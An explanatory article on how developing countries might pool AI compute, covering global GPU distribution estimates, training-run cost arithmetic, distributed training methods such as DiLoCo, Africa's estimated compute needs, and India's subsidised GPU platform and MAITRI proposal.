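# Compute coalitions in the Global South and their effect on access to frontier AI

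## Compute, frontier models and the forms a coalition can take

A compute coalition is an arrangement in which several countries obtain, share or govern compute together. Compute means the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models, along with the chips, data centres and electricity that supply it. Most developing countries have very little of it. The Global South consists of the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, though there is disagreement over whether China and the Gulf states belong. Some of its governments are trying to pool machines or money, or are joining programmes run by a larger state, to get better access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

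Most of these models run on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, reports in its *Topic Overview* (2026) that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeds supply. The usual unit for measuring and pricing compute is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU running for one hour. Because chips vary widely in computing power, researchers often count them in equivalents of the H100, a GPU that the American company Nvidia launched in 2023.

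AI developers use compute for training and inference. To train a model, a developer passes a huge body of text or images through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Training a large model ties up hundreds or thousands of linked GPUs, often for weeks. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A single answer takes little compute, but the total grows with the number of users. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI admitted at *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025), a panel at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, that even OpenAI had underestimated how much inference its users would want. Use rose as the cost of serving its models fell.

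Training and inference also suit different locations. A developer in Lagos can run a training job in Virginia with little disadvantage, but a voice assistant that ran there would respond with an annoying delay. Inference therefore benefits from machines near the user, and older chips are often good enough for it.

### Four levels of access

The least demanding kind of access is through an application programming interface (API), which sends the user's request over the internet to the provider's machines and returns the answer. The user needs only a connection and a means of payment, which helps explain why people in nearly 150 countries use AI even though, as GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) points out, the United States and China largely control the infrastructure. The provider keeps the model, sets the price and terms, and can refuse a customer or reserve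 its strongest models for selected customers.

An open-weight model gives the user more control, because its developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. A ministry or a university can run the model on its own machines, keep its data there, and adapt the model with a little further training on material such as court records or text in a local language. The developer cannot take back a downloaded copy. But Winsta (2025) observes in *The Hidden Costs of AI* that open models still need more computing than many researchers can get, and Cruzes (2026) adds in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* that an open licence does not provide networks or energy either.

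The next level up is for a country or institution to train its own model. This lets it choose the data, languages and design, but requires GPU-hours and scarce engineers. Such a model can be useful in its own field even if it falls far short of the frontier.

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, at a cost that few governments could match. Epoch AI tracks five of the top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five are American or belong to American companies. The writer Dror Poleg added up Epoch's estimates of the compute used to train notable models and found that the United States and China account for nearly all frontier training compute as of August 2026. Epoch's database covers only a selection of models, so his totals are not a full count of national capacity. The United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, notes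 in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that large compute investors discover new capabilities first, while smaller actors benefit later as these spread.

Each of the four levels gives more control than the one before, but not necessarily better AI. A start-up in Nairobi that rents a frontier model through an API gets better answers than a neighbour that runs a modest model of its own. The main dispute is over how much control is worth paying for. On the forum panel, Lau-Schindewolf doubted that everyone needs to worry about getting chips in the same way, so long as everyone can get the benefits. But Elena Estavillo Flores, an economist and former telecommunications regulator in Mexico, said on the same panel that Latin American companies and scientists who want to build AI around the region's own needs lack the compute to do it. According to an account of a similar discussion from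 Duke University, countries that rely on other people's infrastructure lose their leverage over price and access, and researchers without affordable compute cannot test or audit the systems that their governments buy.

Whether an API is enough depends on the use. It is enough for drafting letters or writing software, but less adequate for a health ministry that is not allowed to send patient records abroad, or for work in a language that no large developer has worked on.

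### How the world's compute is distributed

Nobody publishes a full inventory of the world's AI chips. Every figure for national shares is an estimate, and the estimates count different things.

The most recent estimates rest on customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that encloses a chip and connects it to external circuits, so the shipments appear in trade statistics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines these statistics with data on China's domestic production and estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The American share is rising. 何映辰 (2026), reporting from Taipei in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, put it at 78% for the first half of 2026. China's share is higher when measured by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of its chips are weaker models.

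By subtraction, all other countries account for about 18% of the compute added since 2022. That share includes Europe, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states and the Global South outside China.

Customs data can overstate how much compute a developing country has, because some imported chips are later moved to other countries. Epoch AI found trade patterns consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. Its median estimate for all smuggling to China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total compute.

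Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the chips rather than where they are. It starts from manufacturers' sales and assigns the chips to buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's calculation. Google alone had about a quarter, the equivalent of some 5 million H100s. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any they rent abroad. An American company's data centre in São Paulo would count as American by this method and as Brazilian by the customs method.

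Epoch AI cautions that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. This matters for coalitions because it shows that developers can reach even the highest level without owning machines. These companies instead have the money to sign very large contracts, and suppliers who want them as customers.

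In an older estimate, from May 2025, Epoch AI added up the GPU clusters that researchers could identify individually and put the United States' share of global cluster performance at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, advises treating China's share as a lower bound because China discloses so little. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* also shows that the private sector's share of capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public clusters grew too, but much more slowly, which should concern any government planning to pool public machines.

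Data on individual developing countries are scarce. One figure in circulation is that Brazil has 0.2% of the world's computing power. Fabro Steibel, director of the Brazilian civil society institute ITS Rio, gave it while chairing the 2025 panel at the Internet Governance Forum. He also said that Brazil has 1% of the world's data centres, half of Latin America's total. Steibel credited numbers "released this week" to a body that appears in the captions only as "EA", and the captions carry a warning about transcription errors. Without a dataset, readers cannot tell whether the 0.2% refers to AI chips or to computing in general, so it is only a rough indication of size. The order of magnitude is believable, given what a count of cloud facilities found in Brazil.

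### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, a 2024 study led from the University of Oxford, is the source of that count and of vocabulary now used throughout the debate. Its data come from October 2023, when Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins went through the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies, three American (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) and three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent). They listed every "cloud region", a cluster of data centres in one area from which customers can rent computing, and noted which Nvidia GPUs each offered.

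They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and GPUs in 101 of those regions. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States 22. The other 52 lay in 28 countries, which the study sorts by the age of the chips:

- The Compute North has chips suited to training, here the A100 of 2020 or the H100. Besides the two giants, 15 countries qualified, and India was the only one from the Global South.
- The Compute South has only older chips, the V100 of 2017, which can run models but are too slow to train large ones. Its 13 members include Brazil, Chile, Indonesia and South Africa. Switzerland is the odd one out.
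- The Compute Desert is everywhere else: no GPUs for hire from any of the six companies.

Brazil had one GPU region out of 101, with V100s. South Africa was the only African country on the list at all.

The classification is out of date, and it had gaps from the start. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted regions, not GPUs, so a site with a few dozen chips counted the same as one with thousands. They also left out Google's own AI chips, private clusters and government supercomputers. Finland is classed in the Desert because it has no GPU region, although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs. The United Arab Emirates is also classed there, and has since become the site of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus. Lehdonvirta told TIME that the terms are only an analogy to draw attention to global divisions. That is a sensible use for them, but they are unreliable as a guide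 to what a given country has in late 2026.

The study's more durable findings concern why the gap exists. Interviews with ten experts from policy, research and the cloud companies produced two explanations. The first is that new chips go to the United States first and reach other markets later. If that is the only cause, waiting will solve much of the problem. The second is that large clusters are profitable only when they are busy, so companies build them where customers already are, and customers elsewhere send their work there. In that case the gap sustains itself, and a country with scattered demand will keep waiting. The case for coalitions depends largely on the second explanation, since combining the demand of several countries is one way to keep a large cluster busy. The customs figures show the American share still growing, which suggests that waiting has not worked so far.

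### Five forms of coalition

What a coalition can do for its members depends on what they share.

1. *Machine time.* Members give one another's researchers and companies GPU-hours on machines that already exist. Many countries do this at home, where academics apply for time on public clusters, as Raffel (2026), in *Estimating public cluster FLOPS vs. GDP*, describes; a coalition would open the application process across borders. India's shared GPUs, with the related proposal called MAITRI, are the case to look at.
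2. *Purchasing.* Members combine their orders for chips or cloud services to get a better price or better terms, and each then uses its own portion. Economists call this demand aggregation. The model is Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, and the cases are the purchasing alliances and donor-funded networks that borrow from it.
3. *A jointly trained model.* Members contribute data, staff and computing to one model that all of them can use. Latam-GPT, the Latin American language model, is the example.
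4. *A facility that one member hosts.* Several governments pay for a single large site and divide up its capacity. LUMI works this way among European states. In the Global South, African governments' plans to pool compute come closest.
5. *Membership in a programme led by a larger state.* The leading state supplies most of the hardware, money or models, and the members join on terms that it has largely set. WAICO, the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization, is the main case, and the proposal within BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, is near to it.

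Real projects combine these forms. Someone has to supply the computing time for a joint model, and a hosted facility begins with a purchase. The compute that companies and Gulf states supply in Africa is not a form of coalition in itself, because the recipients are customers or partners who share nothing with one another unless they arrange to. An African coalition still has to compete with that offer.

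Three questions apply to every case. The first is which of the four levels of access a coalition's members can reach together but not alone, and for how many users. Announcements tend to give numbers of chips or dollars, but it is hard to infer much about access from either without knowing how many GPU-hours are used and for whom.

Coalitions also differ in what they depend on, which may be a single chip maker, an export licence from Washington, a donor's next budget or a weak electricity grid. Ten countries that form a coalition but all rely on the same supplier share the burden of that dependence without reducing it.

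The last question is who decides how GPU-hours are divided and whether the machines stay on. Neither the location of a data centre nor the nationality of its owner settles this. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compare the two kinds of connection across 47 countries and territories and judge that neither alone gives a government control. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues note, US law enforcement can demand data from an American company wherever its data centre is. A coalition that rents from such a company would be within reach of that law even if the data centre were on a member's own territory.

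## What pooled compute can and cannot do

To train its own model, a coalition first needs enough GPU-hours. It is easy to estimate how many the model requires and how many the members can obtain.

### The cost of a training run

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The cost of a training run is therefore roughly:

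operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many recent models consist of parts called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models, only the active parameters count, meaning those a given token uses.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6×10^11 operations per token, or 9×10^24 in total. An H100 performs about 4×10^14 useful operations a second during training. This is roughly 40% of its rated speed at the usual 16-bit precision, because it spends some time waiting for data and for other chips. The run therefore takes 6.25 million GPU-hours, which a cluster of 3,000 GPUs would complete in about 87 days.

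Training a frontier model takes far more compute. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10^26 operations. At the same speed per GPU, that is 347 million GPU-hours, 56 times as much as the first example. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the biggest runs of late 2026 are probably several times larger than Grok 4's.

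A small pool cannot make up for its size by training a model for years. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish sooner. To complete Grok 4's training computation in nine months, a coalition would need about 53,000 H100s running continuously.

Frontier developers also use a lot of compute for experiments before the final run. Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month (Lee, 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). If it trains at 8-bit precision, which is faster, it could finish the 100-billion-parameter example in just over eight hours, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its speed.

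### Africa's estimated need and India's GPUs

The most specific estimate of a developing region's compute needs comes from Shikoh Gitau, head of the Kenyan technology company Qhala. She presented a "compute demand index" at a panel during the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi (transcript in Digital Watch, *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, 2026). She said Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year for training and research and has about 125,000. The need is equivalent to about 285 GPUs running continuously, and the current supply to about 14.

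Gitau did not explain how she calculated the hours, or say whether anyone had asked researchers and companies what they planned to run. She said that Nigeria ranks first for demand because of its 110 million internet users, large population, and strength in e-commerce and financial services, so the size of the digital market evidently matters a lot.

Tsado and Miller (2025) had already published a similar estimate in *Africa's AI moment*, also without giving a method, of 7 million GPU-hours of unmet demand for training over three years. They also wrote that only 5% of African AI innovators have reliable access to advanced compute. That percentage appears to come from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), which analysed 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network for AI specialists. One percent had GPUs at work, 4% could pay for them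 in the cloud, and the rest used ordinary laptops or a free Google service. Gitau's 5% is a share of hours rather than people, but the figures are so alike that they may well have a common origin, and I would not treat one as confirmation of the other.

Either way, 2.5 million GPU-hours is a modest amount. It would cover 40% of the 100-billion-parameter run, or give each of Zindi's 11,000 data scientists 37 minutes of GPU time a day. The 2,000 GPUs promised by Cassava, a pan-African technology company, would provide 17.5 million hours a year at full use, seven times Gitau's estimate of the need. If her estimate is right, the price of access limits Africa's researchers more than the number of chips on the continent does. Renting an H100 in Africa cost about $13.55 an hour in May 2026, according to a price tracker quoted by allAfrica. At that rate, the 2.5 million hours would cost $34 million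 a year.

The index covers training and research, but not the inference needed to serve the public. If each of Nigeria's 110 million internet users received 1,000 tokens a day, or about 750 words, from the model in the example, each token would take two operations per active parameter, or 2×10^11 in total. GPUs are less efficient at generating text than at training, so this calculation assumes 10^14 useful operations a second per GPU, which produces 500 tokens a second. By this rough estimate, Nigeria alone would need about 22 million GPU-hours a year, nine times Gitau's figure for the whole continent.

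She also suggested that Kenya might want a 200-megawatt facility and Burundi 50 megawatts, which implies a much larger need. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so 50 megawatts would run about 38,000 of them, more than a hundred times the 285 GPUs that the index implies for all of Africa. The megawatt and GPU-hour figures cannot describe the same need, so a coalition planning a purchase has to decide which need it is trying to meet.

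India's national pool, which the government treats as public infrastructure, also has a target of 38,000 GPUs. They could deliver at most 333 million GPU-hours a year. If all were as fast as an H100 and worked on nothing else, they could finish the 100-billion-parameter run in a week. The Grok 4 run would take slightly over a year, and every other user would have to wait.

| | GPU-hours | GPUs running all year |
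|---|---|---|
| Africa's present supply per year, according to Gitau | 125,000 | 14 |
| Africa's need per year, according to Gitau | 2.5 million | 285 |
| Training run: 100 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.25 million | 713 |
| India's 38,000 GPUs, yearly maximum | 333 million | 38,000 |
| Training run the size of Grok 4's | 347 million | 39,600 |

The gap in electricity is just as wide. The 285 GPUs would draw about 0.4 megawatts and India's 38,000 about 50. Epoch AI's September ranking put Colossus 2 in Tennessee at an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power, and in November 2026 its *Our latest work* still described the site as the world's largest AI data centre. McKinsey, cited by the World Economic Forum, estimates demand for data-centre capacity across Africa at about 400 megawatts. Rwanda's power stations have a total capacity of about 406 megawatts. Pools of 285 or 38,000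 GPUs can train useful models, but not frontier ones.

### A national model for Brazil or Mexico

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz et al., 2025) estimates what it would cost Brazil or Mexico to train a model well below the frontier. It assumes 3×10^24 operations, about the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 37 billion active parameters. It then calculates how many GPUs would be needed to finish training in 90 or 150 days, using either H100s at $33,000 each or older A100s at $12,000 each. It adds 30% to the GPU cost for other equipment, plus the cost of electricity.

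The total is $8–14 million with H100s and $19–32 million with A100s. Each A100 is cheaper, but a 90-day run needs over 2,200 of them by the study's formula, compared with about 350 H100s. The longer schedule costs 40% less because it needs fewer chips. Electricity never costs more than $0.4 million. All the scenarios stay below the study's limits for a feasible project: 50,000 GPUs per country, 10 megawatts and $52 million.

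The H100 costs are probably too low by a factor of about three. Malagon and colleagues assume that training runs at 55% of the chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision, or 1.1×10^15 useful operations a second per H100. That is nearly three times the rate in the example above. At that speed, training DeepSeek-V3 would have taken about 750,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used 8-bit precision for much of the work and reported 2.8 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

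The study uses the 16-bit speed for the A100, which makes the H100 look better than it is. If both chips reach 40% of their 16-bit peak, the 90-day run costs about $41 million on H100s and $48 million on A100s. This small difference largely undermines the study's main finding that the choice of chip decides whether a country can afford the project. The study also makes an error in the Brazilian figures. It says they include a 16% import duty, but they are almost identical to Mexico's, which include none.

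The study counts only hardware and electricity. It leaves out staff, data, buildings, trial runs before the final one, and the cost of serving the model afterwards. On the other hand, it assigns the full price of the GPUs to a single model, although their owner could use them for years.

Brazil or Mexico could buy the hardware without partners, even at $40–50 million. Malagon and colleagues point out that Mexico's public internet programme has received about $700 million a year. A coalition therefore matters more for countries with smaller budgets, or as a way to share engineers and data. Any government would also need a reason to spend the money, since DeepSeek-V3 itself has been free to download since December 2024.

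### Sending each job to a free cluster

The simplest way to share clusters across several countries is to run each job entirely on one cluster. A user submits a program and specifies where its data are stored. Scheduling software finds a cluster that has enough idle GPUs and may lawfully hold the data, copies the program and data there, and returns the result.

Pooling compute saves hardware because members rarely all need their machines at the same moment. Suppose four countries each use 100 GPUs on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and each wants enough to meet demand two standard deviations above its average. Separately, they need 160 GPUs each, or 640 in total. If their demands are independent, the standard deviation of the combined demand is 60, so the pool needs 520 GPUs to meet the same standard. The saving shrinks if members' demands peak together, for instance before the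 deadline of a large research conference.

Sharing of this kind raises utilisation, the share of available GPU-hours that is used, but it does not allow bigger jobs. Ten clusters of 100 GPUs have as many chips as one cluster of 1,000, but no single job can use more than 100. For most data scientists on Zindi, 100 GPUs would be plenty. Tsado and Lee write that African developers may wait up to six days for a training result that a competitor in a G7 country gets in 30 minutes.

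Low utilisation makes a pool expensive. At 30% utilisation, Africa would need about 950 GPUs to get the 2.5 million GPU-hours that 285 could deliver at full use. Many African data-centre operators report under-used racks, according to Tsado and Miller, who blame uncertain demand and the high price of GPUs. On Gitau's panel, Martin Tisné of Current AI, a partnership that funds public-interest AI, warned that countries could end up with "white elephants", data centres that hardly anyone uses. Gitau recalled that the African Development Bank, when she worked there, bought computers that nobody had switched on three years later.

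Pooling helps where demand is uneven, but not where people lack the skills, data or electricity to use the machines. A survey by the Science for Africa Foundation (2026) suggests that these problems are widespread. The foundation received 118 responses from institutions in 28 countries, kept 67 after checking their quality, and rated the institutions' overall readiness for scientific computing at 40%. The institutions had weaknesses in software, energy, procurement and skills as well as GPUs. Institutions chose to respond, so the score is not a reliable average for the continent.

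### Training one model across several countries

The harder way is to train one model across distant clusters. In ordinary training, every group of GPUs has a copy of the model and processes its own batch of text. After each step, the groups exchange and average their gradients, which are their proposed changes to the model's parameters. This works over the short, fast cables inside a data centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over a home internet connection would take 5,000 years.

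DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes these exchanges much rarer:

1. Each site receives a copy of the model and a separate portion of the data.
2. It trains alone for a number of steps, up to 500 in the original experiments.
3. It subtracts its new parameters from the old ones and sends the difference.
4. A coordinator averages the differences, updates the shared model, and sends it back to all the sites for another round.

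If M sites start from parameters θ and site m ends with θ_m, the average difference is Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θ_m). The coordinator uses Δ to update θ through a second optimiser with momentum, which carries over part of the previous rounds' direction. The DeepMind researchers found that this gives a much better model than plain averaging, which just subtracts Δ from θ.

Streaming DiLoCo (2025) further reduces the load on the network. The sites send the model in fragments at different times, so training continues during the transfer. They also round each value they send to 4 bits. Epoch AI estimates the combined reduction in bandwidth at about a hundredfold.

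Both versions still make fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its coordinator proceeds once a minimum number of sites have reported and a short grace period for latecomers has passed. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that drops out can catch up and rejoin.

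This would suit a coalition, whose members are likely to have different chips and unreliable electricity. Douillard and colleagues mixed two generations of Google's chips, one 18% slower than the other, and the resulting model was about as good as one from a run in which the faster chips waited for the slower ones. They also simulated a day-night cycle, in which extra chips joined for part of the run. Going from four groups of chips to sixteen during those periods cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for conventional training with the same total compute. Members in distant time zones could similarly lend one another chips that are idle at night.

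Google has also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2–5 gigabits a second (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). In the paper's simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Average accuracy in the experiments was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. But a single company owned all the machines and ran the same software on them, which is a large advantage over a group of governments.

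The links between sites need not be perfect either. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated four sites and a hub connected by long-distance fibre. Network engineers usually aim for 99.999% availability, but losing 2% of the training rounds made no clear difference to a tiny model. Long outages that removed about a quarter of the rounds raised its final error by 16%. A 70-million-parameter model was less affected, though Reddy tested only the early part of its training. It is unknown whether a large model would tolerate the same interruptions late in training.

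Estimates of how much efficiency is lost in this kind of training differ. Drawing on a 2025 study of how DiLoCo scales, Epoch AI estimates that moving from one site to eight is equivalent to a 1.5-fold cut in training compute, so eight equal clusters would do the work of about five. Douillard and colleagues found practically no loss with eight groups on models of up to 9 billion parameters. In a short trial on a simulated link, a 107-billion-parameter model trained with a related method called DiLoCoX ended with a 7.7% higher prediction error than with conventional training, according to 0G, a company that promotes the method. None of these tests comes near 9×10^24 operations, so a coalition planning a run of that size should allow for Epoch AI's larger loss.

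Orion-100B is the largest such run announced so far by number of parameters. It trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 A100s in five American data centres, at about 65% of the speed of a single site, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. Parameter count is a poor guide to compute, however, since at that speed 48 A100s would need about 70 years to process the 15 trillion tokens in the example.

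Covenant-72B is better evidence that a scattered group can produce a usable model. TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* reports that more than 70 participants contributed over ordinary internet connections, and that the model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, scored 65.6. Both articles come from a trade outlet that covers the cryptocurrency network behind the two projects.

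Every participant in Covenant-72B had to hold the entire model. That took eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, at about $50 an hour, according to *Orion-100B*, a post by Macrocosmos, the developer of a rival project. Few universities in poor countries could pay that for months, although a national cluster could meet the requirement. The requirement also benefits coalition members, because each ends up with a full copy of the model that the others cannot take away.

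Distributed training is unlikely to bring such groups to the frontier soon. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. The compute used in these runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and at those rates would take five and a half years to catch up. Epoch AI doubts they will catch up this decade, mainly because it expects their organisers to struggle to gather enough chips. Large companies can use the same methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites.

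Some of the work that follows initial training is easier to distribute. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempted answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Sites can generate the answers separately, even if their copies of the model are a few updates old. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. A coalition could do the same with an open-weight model and tasks in its members' languages, if someone can write a reliable scoring program.

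### Distance and delay

On the same panel as Gitau, Shaun Seow, who heads the donor network Philanthropy Asia Alliance, rejected the idea of sharing compute between India and Indonesia. He said the two are 10,000 kilometres apart and that with a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds "it's just not going to work". Delhi and Jakarta are about 5,000 kilometres apart, but the delay is realistic. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, so a round trip takes at least 50 milliseconds. The delay matters more for work that often has to stop and wait for a signal.

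Seow is right about one kind of training. GPUs inside a cluster often split each layer of a model and exchange results several times per layer. With 60 layers and four exchanges in each, a delay of 100 milliseconds per exchange would add 24 seconds to every step, and a long run has hundreds of thousands of steps. Splitting a model this way between Delhi and Jakarta would be impractical.

With DiLoCo, the delay hardly matters. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect model with 10 billion parameters, the sites trained alone for about 38 minutes and then exchanged updates for seven. A delay of a tenth of a second is less than 0.01% of that cycle. The length of the exchange depended on bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second. An update for a 100-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per value is 50 gigabytes, which takes 80 seconds to send at 5 gigabits per second and nearly seven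 minutes at 1 gigabit per second.

Batch work, such as translating an archive of court records overnight, is even less sensitive to network delay. The user sends the files and collects the results when the job finishes, so the delay isn't noticeable. But moving a very large dataset can be slow. Fifteen trillion tokens of text come to roughly 60 terabytes, which would take five and a half days to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second link.

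Distance affects some interactive uses more than others. A chatbot, for example, usually takes a good fraction of a second to begin its answer and several more seconds to write it, and distance adds 100 milliseconds only once, at the start. Many African companies already work with such delays. The round trip to London takes about 114 milliseconds from Lagos and 166 from Johannesburg, according to the cloud company Spheron. Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026) reports that firms that send work abroad also pay transit fees and do extra compliance work.

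The delay matters more for voice assistants and for checks that must finish before a payment goes through. CIO Africa lists shorter delays, achieved by placing machines closer to users, among the basic requirements for AI in health, finance and government. If an AI agent calls a remote model a hundred times in a row, a 100-millisecond delay on each call would add ten seconds. That is tolerable in a task that takes half an hour, but not while a customer waits at a counter.

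Seow also objected that Indonesia requires some data to stay in the country, which a faster cable would not change. Members can avoid much of the difficulty if they share machines for training and batch work on data that is allowed to leave the country, and each run a copy of the finished model at home, where older GPUs may be enough.

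## India's shared GPUs and the MAITRI proposal

India's national compute platform has more GPUs than its users take up, and it rents them out far below the usual price. That makes India an obvious candidate to lend compute to other countries. In February 2026 a senior Indian official presented MAITRI (Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure), a platform for sharing AI resources between countries. The acronym is also the Hindi word for friendship. So far MAITRI is only a proposal, and the subsidised GPUs go to Indian users.

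### How the platform works

The platform is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the Indian cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (roughly $1.1 billion). More than 40% of the budget goes on compute subsidies, according to an analysis cited in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026).

The state owns very few of the GPUs. Private cloud and data-centre companies supply the rest and rent them out through a government website, the IndiaAI Compute Portal. To enrol, a company bids an hourly price for each type of chip it offers, and the lowest bid, known as the L1 price, is the benchmark. The first round brought in ten companies with 18,693 GPUs, and the second added four more companies, as Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports. The suppliers include companies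 from the Reliance and Tata groups, two of India's largest conglomerates, and specialists such as Yotta and E2E Networks.

The government has also ordered its own machine, rated at about 1.1×10^18 operations a second, for a data centre in Delhi. If that rating is for 16-bit precision, the machine is equivalent to about 1,100 H100s.

The state pays part of the hourly price and the user pays the rest. After three rounds of bidding, the average lowest-bid (L1) price was about ₹115 per GPU-hour, and about ₹140 for an H100. In July 2025, users were paying an average of ₹65 (about 70 US cents), and ₹92 for an H100, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. The prices come from different dates, but they imply a subsidy of a little over two-fifths on average and about a third for an H100. The information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has said the ₹65 rate is nearly a third of the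 global average.

*Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, sets out who may apply. A start-up needs official recognition and some experience in AI. A researcher needs an h-index of at least 5, meaning five papers with at least five citations each, or a similar record. Small businesses and government bodies are also eligible. All applicants must submit a detailed project proposal. Requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for 26 days, get automatic approval once a month, and a committee reviews larger requests.

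By March 2026 the mission had approved 190 projects. Government entities had 78 of them, start-ups and small businesses 76, and academics and researchers 27, according to IANS (2026), an Indian news agency.

Opinions differ on who should get the most GPU time. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development body at the Indian Institute of Science, says a first-come-first-served system would favour institutions that are already good at writing proposals. He would give researchers in safety and Indian languages a basic allocation with little paperwork, and give start-ups more once they had shown results. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India would rather concentrate the GPUs on a few strong groups, because scale matters greatly for frontier models. But the whole platform is too small for a frontier training run, so concentrating the GPUs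 could produce better Indian models but not frontier ones.

### Promised, installed and used GPUs

India's official count rose from 18,417 GPUs after the first round to 34,333 in May 2025, according to the government's e-governance division (NeGD, 2025), and reached 38,231 in March 2026. The count includes all GPUs that providers have agreed to supply, and many took a long time to arrive. Only about 17,300 were installed when the count stood at 34,333, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. Two of the first ten providers, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had not yet installed theirs.

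On 17 February 2026, during the AI summit in New Delhi, Vaishnaw announced another 20,000 GPUs. Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026) put the timetable at a week, while the government's note, PIB's *India's AI Moment* (2026), promised them "in the coming weeks". Some press reports have since put the total at 62,000. But the government's Digital India website, last updated on 5 November 2026, still lists more than 38,000, so there is little sign that the extra GPUs are available to users.

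Many of the existing GPUs are idle. In March 2026, telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* reported that users were running only a fifth of the GPUs on the portal. Figures from the Economic Times, relayed by veda.ng, are similar. Providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, and the mission had assigned 12,638 to users, who were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. Takshashila Institution gives a higher figure of 15,114 GPUs in use, by just over 300 users. That is close to two-fifths of the pool, about the same as the assigned share in the Economic Times figures, so it may well include GPUs that users had been assigned but were not running.

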